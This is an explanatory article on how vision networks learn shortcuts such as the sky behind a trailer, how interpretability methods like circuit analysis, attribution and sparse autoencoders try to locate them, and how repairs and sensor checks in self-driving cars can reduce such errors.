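Circuit analysis tries to explain how a network computes a feature. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced several circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

Researchers first find out what a unit (a single filter) responds to by looking at the photographs that activate it most and at artificial pictures that a computer has adjusted to activate it as strongly as possible. They do the same for units in the layer before, then read the weights between the two layers. The weights between each pair of units form a small grid, such as 5 by 5, which shows where the earlier feature has to appear to raise or lower the later unit's activation.

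One unit in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights show that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so it depends at least roughly on how parts are arranged and is more than a detector of metallic texture. Anyone who has the network's weights can test this explanation. The side of a box trailer has wheels at the bottom but no windows above them, so the unit should respond less strongly to a trailer than to a car.

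The next layer is much harder to explain because the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly seem to detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a single car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so later layers can usually still distinguish the two.

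In an invented example, ten units each respond to a different kind of dog, with a value of 1.0 for that kind and 0 for the others. A car produces a value of 0.3 in all ten. A filter in the next layer adds up the ten values, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. A dog produces 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0, and a car produces 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. The filter detects cars, although none of the ten units would look like a car detector if examined individually. Deleting one unit lowers the car result only from 1.5 to 1.2. Deleting all ten removes the car signal, but it also removes the dog signals, so an engineer can't tell which loss caused a change in the label.

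Superposition also produces units with several unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The artificial pictures that activate it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit doesn't seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

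Even the best-understood circuits are only partly explained. For units in InceptionV1 that detect curves, the researchers gathered seven kinds of evidence and set weights by hand that largely reproduced the units' behaviour, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They reached these results after thousands of hours of study, and they call their general claims about features and circuits speculative. InceptionV1 is also small and old by current standards.

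### Which training pictures taught the error?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training picture pushed the network towards a particular answer. The two-cue model, which used surroundings and posts or wheels to tell billboards from trailers, is simple enough to calculate this exactly. A training step on one picture with cues x₁′ and x₂′ adds η(t′ − p′)x′ to each weight, where η is the learning rate, t′ the correct answer and p′ the model's current probability of "billboard". The score z of a test picture with cues x₁ and x₂ therefore changes by

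η(t′ − p′)(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

After ten steps of training, this model gives a trailer against the sky a 75 per cent probability of being a billboard. The table shows how one more step on each kind of training picture would change that trailer's billboard score, with η set to 1.

| Training picture | Share of training set | Change in billboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard against the sky | 47.5% | +0.07 |
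| Trailer on the road | 47.5% | +0.07 |
| Trailer against the sky | 2.5% | −0.94 |
| Billboard against the road | 2.5% | −0.94 |

Correctly labelled pictures of trailers on the road make the error worse by as much as pictures of billboards do, because both train the model to rely on the surroundings. Each picture has a tiny effect, but together they outweigh the few that train the model to do the opposite (0.066 against 0.047, averaged over the training set). An engineer looking for a single picture that caused the error wouldn't find one. The pictures with the largest individual effects are the few that reduce the error.

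Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) extend the same idea to a real network in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They calculate how the penalty on the training picture changes with each weight, and do the same for the test picture. They multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the products, then repeat this for copies of the weights saved during training and add the results. A large positive total means that learning from the training picture reduced the penalty on the test picture.

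An engineer can check directly by retraining the network without the suspected pictures, but this takes a lot of computation and also changes the network in other ways. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared a related estimate with retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and found that the estimate was fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Removing a whole group, such as every billboard photographed against the sky, should have a larger and more reliable effect than removing one picture, but the engineer must already suspect the sky to choose that group.

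### A shortcut with no single location

If a shortcut were stored in one layer, engineers could at least narrow their search. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized this way by adding them to training pictures. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from ten classes. The digit matched the photograph's class almost every time in the skewed training set and was random in the clean one.

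Researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side. They trained the first copy only on clean pictures. In the second, they reused some blocks from the first and trained the others on skewed pictures, so that these adapted to the reused blocks. They also did the reverse, reusing blocks trained on skewed pictures and training the rest on clean ones. All the blocks had the same amount of training, and the researchers then measured errors on clean test pictures.

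A ResNet-18 trained entirely on clean pictures mislabelled 4.3 per cent of them, and one trained entirely on skewed pictures mislabelled 25.3 per cent. The table breaks down this 21-point difference, with each figure given as a percentage of it.

| Block | Extra error avoided when only this block comes from the clean copy | Extra error remaining when only this block comes from the skewed copy |
|---|---|---|
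| 1 (nearest the image) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 46.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 5.1 |
| 6 (final layer) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 143.9 | 10.7 |

If one block contained the whole shortcut, its row would be close to 100 in both columns. The first column adds up to more than 100 because training either of two blocks on clean pictures can prevent the same errors. Almost no errors remain in the second column, presumably because the other five blocks learn to work around the one that had skewed data. The shortcut depends on how the blocks interact, so dividing it into a separate share for each block doesn't work.

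Tsoy and Konstantinov then borrowed several blocks at once, starting with the one nearest the image. The earlier blocks mostly made the misleading cue easier to use, and the later ones mostly lost the useful cue. In ResNet-18, about three quarters of the extra error disappeared when the first five blocks came from the skewed copy and the final layer adapted to them using clean pictures. The table gives only 2.7 per cent for the final layer because, in the arrangement it covers, that layer learned with the clean copy's features and could not adjust to those of the five skewed blocks. The larger figure is consistent with Vasudeva and colleagues' result with digits and vehicles, where retraining only the final layer also helped.

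Where the shortcut arose also changed with the cue and the network's design. In a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect of making the digit easier to use. When the shortcut was a link between hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, the fifth block accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect in all four designs tested. The location of one shortcut is therefore a poor guide to the location of the next. The experiment measures average errors, so it can't locate the cause of one mislabelled trailer.

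### Equal scores, different networks

An investigator who can't get the network that made an error might train another with the same design and data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why this could fail. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures that were pixelated or had altered contrast.

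Two copies that differ in accuracy on pixelated pictures have learned different rules, though they may still use the same cues. The researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score leave several rules possible. Carter and colleagues also concluded that networks trained on the same pictures can rely on different patterns. A replacement network might make the same error about the trailer for another reason, or not make it at all.

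### Parts of CLIP that have names

In some models, researchers can attach words to internal parts fairly directly. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers can compare one part's contribution to an image's list with the list for a phrase. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) write an image's final list as a sum of contributions from different layers, image patches and attention heads, which are small units within a transformer layer that combine information from different patches. For each head, they search for phrases that account for how its contribution varies from image to image.

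Some heads had a recognisable role, such as colour, shape, number or location. The researchers tested these roles on Waterbirds, a collection of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When they removed the contributions of the location heads in one version of CLIP, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 48 to about 73 per cent. The heads labelled with location had therefore contributed to the errors.

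Many heads had no clear role, and the phrase assigned to a head is only the best match in the list the researchers supplied. The method also covers only what a head adds directly to the output, not its effect on later layers. A detector trained only on boxes and category labels has no text to compare its features with, so the method can't name the detector's parts without an extra step.

### Sparse autoencoders

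A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the list of numbers at one position in a layer, x, and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction (a fixed pattern of values across the layer's units), and each z is the amount of that direction present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x closely while keeping most of the z values at zero. If it works, a car signal spread over ten dog units becomes a single direction with its own z. Researchers call each direction and its z a feature. They can remove feature k by subtracting zₖdₖ from x and running the later layers on what remains.

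Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used this to remove suspected shortcuts. They selected features more active on pictures containing a cue than on pictures without it. When the cue was misleading text, like the note saying "iPod" on an apple, they removed 495 of 49,152 features. Accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading text rose from 66 to 72 per cent, 63 to 67 and 54 to 79. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

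Backgrounds were much harder to remove than text. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose only from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, or to 36.6 per cent when the researchers accepted losses of up to 4 per cent on other combinations. They suggest that diffuse features such as land and water become entangled with others as the image passes through the network. Sky behind a trailer is also diffuse, so it might be harder to remove than text too. As with the heatmap methods, the researchers had to suspect a cue before they could select its features.

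When the researchers turned each of 12,000 sampled features in a late layer up to its maximum, only 1,322 (11 per cent) passed their threshold for a strong, focused effect on the output. Some of the others may affect the output only in combination, and some may correspond to things missing from the 5,000-word vocabulary used to measure the effects.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The formula uses ≈ because the autoencoder never reproduces x exactly. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These autoencoders left between 4.5 and 10.5 per cent of the variation in a layer unexplained.

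The part of x that an autoencoder fails to reproduce may matter more to the label than its size suggests. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) improved CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12 per cent by amplifying the sparse features active in each picture. They also found that the features most important for reproducing x need not be the most useful for the prediction. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce nearly all of x and still lose the detail that put "billboard" ahead of "trailer".

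The percentage of variation that an autoencoder explains can also be misleading. In some networks, a few enormous values account for nearly all the variation in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that an autoencoder can explain 99.96 per cent of the total variation while missing 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant pattern these values form. They reduced the problem by removing this pattern before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards.

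### Does the feature belong to the network?

Autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the autoencoder more than the vision model. Li tested this with three combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size, training five autoencoders for each. Li sampled 128 features from every autoencoder and paired each feature with its closest match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

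For each pair, Li removed the original feature, recorded how the vision model's output changed, and then did the same with its match. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12 per cent for a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent for a late layer of SigLIP and 70 per cent for a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder. When Li shuffled the matches at random, none passed, so the original matches had captured something real about the vision models.

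But many features didn't carry over to other autoencoders. Of the 640 sampled in each of the three combinations, only 50, 211 and 368 respectively passed with their matches in all four other autoencoders. Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. An engineer who blames a trailer error on "feature 407" of one autoencoder should therefore train a few more autoencoders and check whether removing the matching feature also corrects the label.

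### Features without names

Even a stable feature may be hard to describe. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images or regions that activate it most, but *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) points out that two features can be active in nearly the same places and represent different properties. One might respond to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Features for "white" and "flat" would be similarly hard to tell apart on the side of a white trailer.

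Their solution is to turn a feature up or down and use a decoder, a network that converts features back into a picture, to show what changes. If turning the feature down made the trailer's side grey, that would suggest the feature responds to whiteness. If it added ribs to the side, that would suggest flatness. The decoder may also add details unrelated to the feature, so Gu and colleagues tested whether the pictures helped to predict the feature's behaviour. They gave a current vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate that feature more. These are the results for photographs of cars, using features from DINOv3.

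| Evidence about the feature | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| A written description | 61.5 |
| Images that activate it strongly | 67.4 |
| Images that activate it strongly and weakly | 73.2 |
| The same images, with the decoder's pictures | 74.3 |

Guessing would be right half the time. The written description did worst, even though the same model wrote it. This suggests that words leave out much of what a feature responds to. The decoder's pictures raised the best alternative's score by about one point, but slightly lowered the score on ImageNet. Even with all the evidence, about a quarter of the choices were wrong.

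Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a similar result in a different way. A language model read captions of image patches and how strongly each patch activated a feature, then wrote a description of the feature. It used the description to predict activations on other patches. The average correlations between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the autoencoders reproduced 89 to 99 per cent of the variation. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the captions, which leave out visual detail. Other standard measures of the features' interpretability mostly disagreed with this one and with each other.

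Better descriptions may not solve the whole problem, because networks can also use patterns too faint for people to see. An engineer could use activation patching to show that a feature responding to such a pattern caused the trailer's wrong label, yet still be unable to describe the pattern or look for it in other photographs.

### What an outside investigator can get

All these methods require the weights, which carmakers generally keep private. Knight noted in 2016 that Tesla hadn't disclosed precisely how Autopilot worked, and the NTSB still depended on Tesla's account of the software when it investigated the Delray Beach crash.

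An investigator with the network's weights could recompute its features from the crash by running it on the same input, even if the car didn't record them. The weights and the code that resized and adjusted the camera image would have to come from the software version in the car. If the network combined several frames, the investigator would need the earlier ones too. Saved video may differ from what the network received, since compression changes pixels. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the original error, patching the rerun's features can't explain that error. A log of the labels and scores from the crash would let the investigator check whether the rerun matches.

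Training-data attribution requires even more, including the training collection, which may contain millions of private pictures. The manufacturer could run the analysis itself and share the results, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of pictures and comparisons. Training a substitute network wouldn't solve this problem, for the reasons D'Amour and colleagues found.

In 2016, Marginal Revolution's blog post *Will we understand why driverless cars do what they do?* quoted Knight's warning and asked how regulators who want proof of safety in advance would handle such software. Regulators can now ask for better methods. An engineer with the weights and the right images can often find an internal feature that changes the label on a particular picture, so "hard (though not impossible)" is a little too pessimistic about that narrow task. It is still a fair description of working out what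 the feature responds to and why training produced it. An investigator without the weights can do none of this and can only test the network's inputs and outputs.

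## Can such errors be prevented or repaired?

Engineers can often reduce an error without knowing exactly what caused it. If a network labels trailers "billboard", they can show it more trailers, change how training weighs its mistakes, or leave the network alone and have another part of the car check its output. The first two repairs can fail if engineers misjudge which cue misled the network, and the third can make the car brake needlessly.

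### Adding the missing pictures

The most direct repair is to add correctly labelled pictures of the problem to the training data. Li Auto, the maker of the car that took a pictured vehicle for a real one, did this for a separate fault. One night, a driver in Shanghai saw on his car's screen a person running behind him at more than 60 km/h. According to Pandaily's *Visual Perception Bug Found in Li Auto's L8 Pro*, the company explained that headlights or street lamps shining on water drops could form a halo in the rear camera's picture. Its engineers added halo pictures to the training data as negative examples, meaning pictures with nobody in them. The company was still checking the new version when it announced this, and gave no error rates. Meanwhile, it advised drivers to use the rear wiper.

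Adding a few pictures may not be enough to prevent the error. In the two-cue model, the surroundings matched the label in 95 of every 100 training pictures. If engineers add ten pictures of trailers against the sky and ten of billboards against the road to those 100, the first training step still adds 0.29 to the weight for the surroundings and only 0.25 to the weight for posts and wheels. They would have to add 90 such pictures in total before the surroundings stopped predicting the label.

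New pictures can also teach the network a new shortcut. If none of the halo pictures in the training data contain people, the network can learn to treat a halo as evidence that nobody is there, and it may miss a real pedestrian behind the car on a wet night. The engineers should therefore include halo pictures with people in them. They should also balance pictures of vans printed on billboards with pictures of real vans parked in front of billboards.

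Software can make some of the extra pictures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, hide the parts of a picture that matter most to the network and train it to give the same label without them. For a photograph of a goose, their method picks a similar label that also scores highly, such as "coot". It then searches, one region at a time, for the regions whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose", and fills them with blurred or averaged colours. The network trains on both versions, with the penalty

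L(original picture, "goose") + λ × L(edited picture, "goose")

where λ sets how much the edited picture counts. For a version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5.70 per cent and on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, by 18.04 per cent.

These are large gains, but the network may still be using shortcuts, because the method trains it to use whatever evidence is left. If the software hides a trailer's wheels and keeps the label "trailer", the network may learn to rely more on the road.

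### Training for the worst group

Researchers often test repairs on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to identify which kind of bird is shown. In training, the background matches the bird about 95 per cent of the time, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and researchers report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, usually one in which the background doesn't match the bird.

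Average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on one group of images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added a second misleading cue to Waterbirds, a watermark that matched the bird 90 per cent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 98.9 per cent on average but 66.5 per cent on images where both cues misled. If the two cues vary independently, both mislead in one image in 200, so getting a third of those wrong lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

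A method called GroupDRO changes what training tries to reduce. If L₁ to L₄ are the average penalties in the four groups and π₁ to π₄ are the groups' shares of the training pictures, then

ordinary training minimises π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + π₃L₃ + π₄L₄

GroupDRO minimises max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

Pictures of trailers across the road are rare, so they barely affect the average penalty. If such trailers formed their own group, GroupDRO would concentrate training on them as long as their penalty was the highest. But once a network has memorised the few pictures in a group, their penalty is close to zero, so GroupDRO has nothing left to correct.

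Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, on a set of pictures with balanced groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the pictures it got wrong the first time. Alavi ran these methods on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a collection of car pictures in which the background and a second object both usually match the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

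| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR (last layer only) | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| Exact edits of the misleading cues | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Edits made by an image generator | 80.0 | 72.0 |

Retraining one layer did better than GroupDRO on both collections, which fits the finding by Vasudeva and colleagues that a network can compute the right cue but give it too little weight. All three established methods need someone to label at least some pictures by group. For the trailer, someone would have to suspect that the sky was causing the error and then record which pictures contain it.

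The last two rows show Alavi's own approach, which trains the network on copies of the pictures with the suspected cue changed. Exact edits are possible with Waterbirds because researchers made its pictures by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and they can paste each bird onto a different background without leaving a trace. A carmaker wouldn't have this advantage. When an image generator made the edits, only 14 to 43 per cent of those that passed an automatic check really changed the background, and much of the gain disappeared.

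Last-layer retraining fails when the network has never learned the right features. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, each of which matched the label 95 per cent of the time. It scored 99.2 per cent on average and 0.0 on the worst group. DFR raised the worst-group score to only 43.6 per cent, and GroupDRO raised it to 34.4. These methods had few useful examples, because all four cues should mislead together in about one picture in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000. Training the whole network on edited pictures reached 71.3 per cent, close to the roughly 73 per cent possible from the animals alone.

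Engineers can also use regularisation, meaning penalties that discourage a network from relying too heavily on any one feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found that such methods can suppress the features that matter along with the shortcuts. For example, a network discouraged from using straight edges might stop confusing trailers with billboards but also become worse at recognising real billboards.

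### Correcting the heatmap

If a heatmap shows that a network labels trailers by the sky, it is natural to penalise the network until the heatmap moves to the trailer. This is explanation-guided training. People mark where the object is, and the training penalty becomes

penalty for the wrong label + λ × penalty for a heatmap that misses the object

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether improving a network's heatmap also improves its behaviour. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut was random.

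One of their methods penalised heatmap importance outside the object, and another matched the heatmap to the object's outline. These raised the share of importance that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A simpler method, which also trained the network on pictures showing only the object, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method, λ, by its accuracy on pictures with a random shortcut.

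In one case, a combination of methods reduced a network's reliance on the coloured square and shifted its heatmaps towards the clothing. But the heatmaps also became less accurate at showing which pixels affected the output. The researchers think that training changed the heatmaps more than it changed the network's behaviour. A developer who judged the repair by the heatmaps would overestimate how well it worked.

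Showing the network only the object worked best for the corner square and for strongly misleading backgrounds, and less reliably for the tint, which also covers the object. Similarly, cutting the trailer out of its picture removes the sky but leaves the trailer white, flat and rectangular. If one of those cues caused the error, this repair would not fix it.

### Guidance from language

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two versions of a repair that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. In the explicit version, a language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers, and training encourages the pictures' features to be as similar as their descriptions are. The implicit version passes the picture's features through a fixed block taken from a language model before the final layer. The table gives percentage accuracy on Waterbirds.

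| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Land birds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Water birds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Land birds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Water birds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Performance on the worst group improves by over 60 per cent in relative terms, but the best model still mislabels four out of five water birds on land. (These figures aren't comparable with Alavi's, since the two studies trained their networks differently.) Explicit guidance may have been of little use here. With two classes there are only two descriptions, so the language model supplies a single number for how similar land birds and water birds are, which can't direct the network to a bill or a webbed foot.

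### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Real pictures contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one can make another more harmful. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem, along with ImageNet-W, which tests whether models rely on watermarks. It found that nearly every modern vision model used watermarks as a shortcut, and that even methods designed to combat shortcuts struggled when there were several.

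Alavi's explanation is that cues act like votes. In a simple linear model, each cue has a fixed strength, and the model picks the right label if the cues for that label outweigh the cues against it. Suppose a model that tells trailers from billboards gives wheels or posts a strength of 1, surroundings 2 and lettering 1.5. Lettering matters because most billboards in the training set have large lettering and most trailers don't. Engineers then remove the influence of the surroundings. If the total is positive, the network correctly answers "trailer".

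| Trailer | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain side, road behind | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Plain side, sky behind | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Lettered side, road behind | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Lettered side, sky behind | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The repair improves the worst case from −2.5 to −0.5, but the network now mislabels a lettered trailer on an ordinary road, which it used to label correctly. The lettering has no more influence than before, but the road used to outweigh it, and the repair removed that accidental correction. This differs slightly from the original description of the effect, in which reliance on the other shortcut grows.

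Real networks behaved much as this model predicts. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the influence of the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the first method and 85.8 with the second, and it reached 98.2 when Alavi dealt with both cues. On UrbanCars, JTT closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the one due to the second object.

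Shortcuts also compete when a network first learns them. *MiMu* (2025) reports that adding watermarks to training pictures made a model rely less on the background, so its performance was between the results for either shortcut alone. A repair that removes the watermarks might therefore make the model rely more on the background again.

### Checks outside the network

Engineers can add a second sensor, compare frames over time, or look for solid objects without naming them, so that a car doesn't rely on one label from one camera frame. The table compares these checks for two errors, one where a detector has labelled the trailer "billboard" and one where it has mistaken a picture of a van on a billboard for a real van.

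| Check | White trailer across the road | Van printed on a billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Detects an echo, but may discard it as a fixed sign | Confirms something solid, and may place an overhead board in the lane |
| Lidar | Finds a surface at windscreen height | Finds a flat panel beside or above the lane |
| Several frames | Helps if the label changes from frame to frame | Confirms the false van, unless the software also checks its movement |
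| Detection without labels | Reports filled space ahead, whatever its name | Reports a board, which matters only if it blocks the lane |

Comparing frames works best against brief errors. If a model falsely detected an object on empty road in 10 per cent of frames, and each error were independent, it would make the error in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. But the printed van looks like a van in every frame, so the model's errors aren't independent. Movement is more informative, because an overhead board rises in the picture and leaves at the top as the car approaches, while a real van stays on the road.

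Waiting for more frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second. The car at Delray Beach would have covered about 50 feet in that time, and the truck entered its path only about 2.6 seconds before the collision.

Detecting obstacles without labeling them suits the trailer best, because it doesn't depend on naming the object correctly. Software uses lidar or several cameras to estimate which parts of the space ahead are filled, and the car brakes if it can't fit through. But the software has to check the space up to the car's height, because the road continues under a high trailer.

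Measurements from the road are scarce and hard to interpret. Tesla dropped radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in mid-2021, and from that November NHTSA received a growing number of complaints that these cars slowed suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the change to cameras alone. This is consistent with radar having prevented some false alarms, but Tesla changed the software along with the sensors, so it isn't a controlled comparison.

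### The cost of braking for signs

Any of these checks could be set to make the car brake whenever there is doubt, but signs are common and crossing trailers are rare, so most of the braking could be needless. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million overhead signs and meets ten trailers across the road. A camera system that brakes for nine of the trailers and 0.1 per cent of the signs would brake 1,009 times, 1,000 of them needlessly. To reduce the needless brakings to nine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0009 per cent.

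Suppose engineers add a second sensor that catches eight of the ten trailers and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of signs. If the two sensors err independently, the results depend heavily on how the engineers combine them.

| The car brakes when | Trailers caught, out of 10 | Needless brakings |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports an obstacle | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| Both sensors report one | 7.2 | 10 |
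| Either sensor reports one | 9.8 | 10,990 |

Requiring the two sensors to agree before the car brakes removes 99 per cent of the needless brakings but nearly triples the number of missed trailers. Tesla's automatic braking required this agreement at Delray Beach, and the sensors never agreed. In practice, their errors wouldn't be fully independent, since a low steel gantry could cause errors in both.

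Whether 1,000 needless brakings are too many depends on the harm they do. If hitting a trailer is M times as harmful as a needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real obstacle is above

1 / (1 + M)

If M is 1,000, that is about 0.1 per cent. The camera alone passes easily, because 0.9 per cent of its brakings are for real trailers. But most drivers would think a car was broken if it was wrong 99 out of every 100 times it braked, and they might switch the system off.

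NHTSA has investigated similar false alarms in real vehicles. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers Volkswagen Atlas cars that braked with no apparent obstruction ahead. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Freightliner and Western Star trucks whose systems may "inaccurately identify an object". The Tesla inquiry concerned slowing under cruise control, which the agency distinguishes from emergency braking.

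| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks, 2017–2022 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 |

These counts of reports can't give a rate of false alarms, because nobody knows how many drivers didn't complain or how many signs they passed. They do suggest that the harm varies greatly. In the Tesla complaints, drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. The truck manufacturer said that most of its false alarms were very brief and reduced speed by about five mph, but 13 of the truck reports involved an alleged injury.

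Trucks of the same models and years with a different braking system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims, so engineers can evidently reduce false alarms. But the inquiry didn't report how many real obstacles each system missed, and OnGuard may have had fewer claims partly because it braked less often for real obstacles too.

### Testing a repair

The picture that exposed an error is a poor test of the repair, because the network may have memorised it. Engineers need to test the network on new pictures that were not used in training or in choosing between repairs. For example, if they added pictures of trailers from one motorway to the training data, they should test the network on pictures of trailers from other motorways.

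Testing a repair also takes more pictures than a fleet is likely to collect by chance. If a repaired network correctly labels ten out of ten new trailers, its true accuracy could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that it is at least 99 per cent accurate takes 299 different trailers without an error. Showing that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent takes more still, about 3,000 signs without a false alarm.

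The new pictures should separate the rival cues, as the four groups of photographs used to diagnose ADNet did. After a repair meant to reduce reliance on the sky, the model should identify trailers against the sky about as accurately as trailers against trees. The engineers should also test it on lettered trailers, ribbed trailers and real billboards. Alavi recommends reporting results for every combination of misleading cues, since a repair can improve accuracy on the worst group while reducing it on another.

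Engineers should also rerun old cases, including those the network used to get right. In the example with lettering, only the previously correct pictures would have revealed the new error. Engineers should then repeat the repair from different random starting points. When Alavi's method had to find the shortcuts in UrbanCars and edit them with a generator, accuracy on the worst group ranged from 64.8 to 76.8 per cent over three runs.

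If the repair used edited pictures, someone has to check a sample of them. Alavi deliberately included edits that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When these made up 5 per cent of the edited pictures, and the repair covered only the background, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Driver complaints after release are a weak substitute for such tests. Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022 to reduce the sudden slowing, and NHTSA recorded only 45 incidents in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The updates probably helped, but the agency also found that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of its own inquiry, so fading publicity may explain part of the drop.
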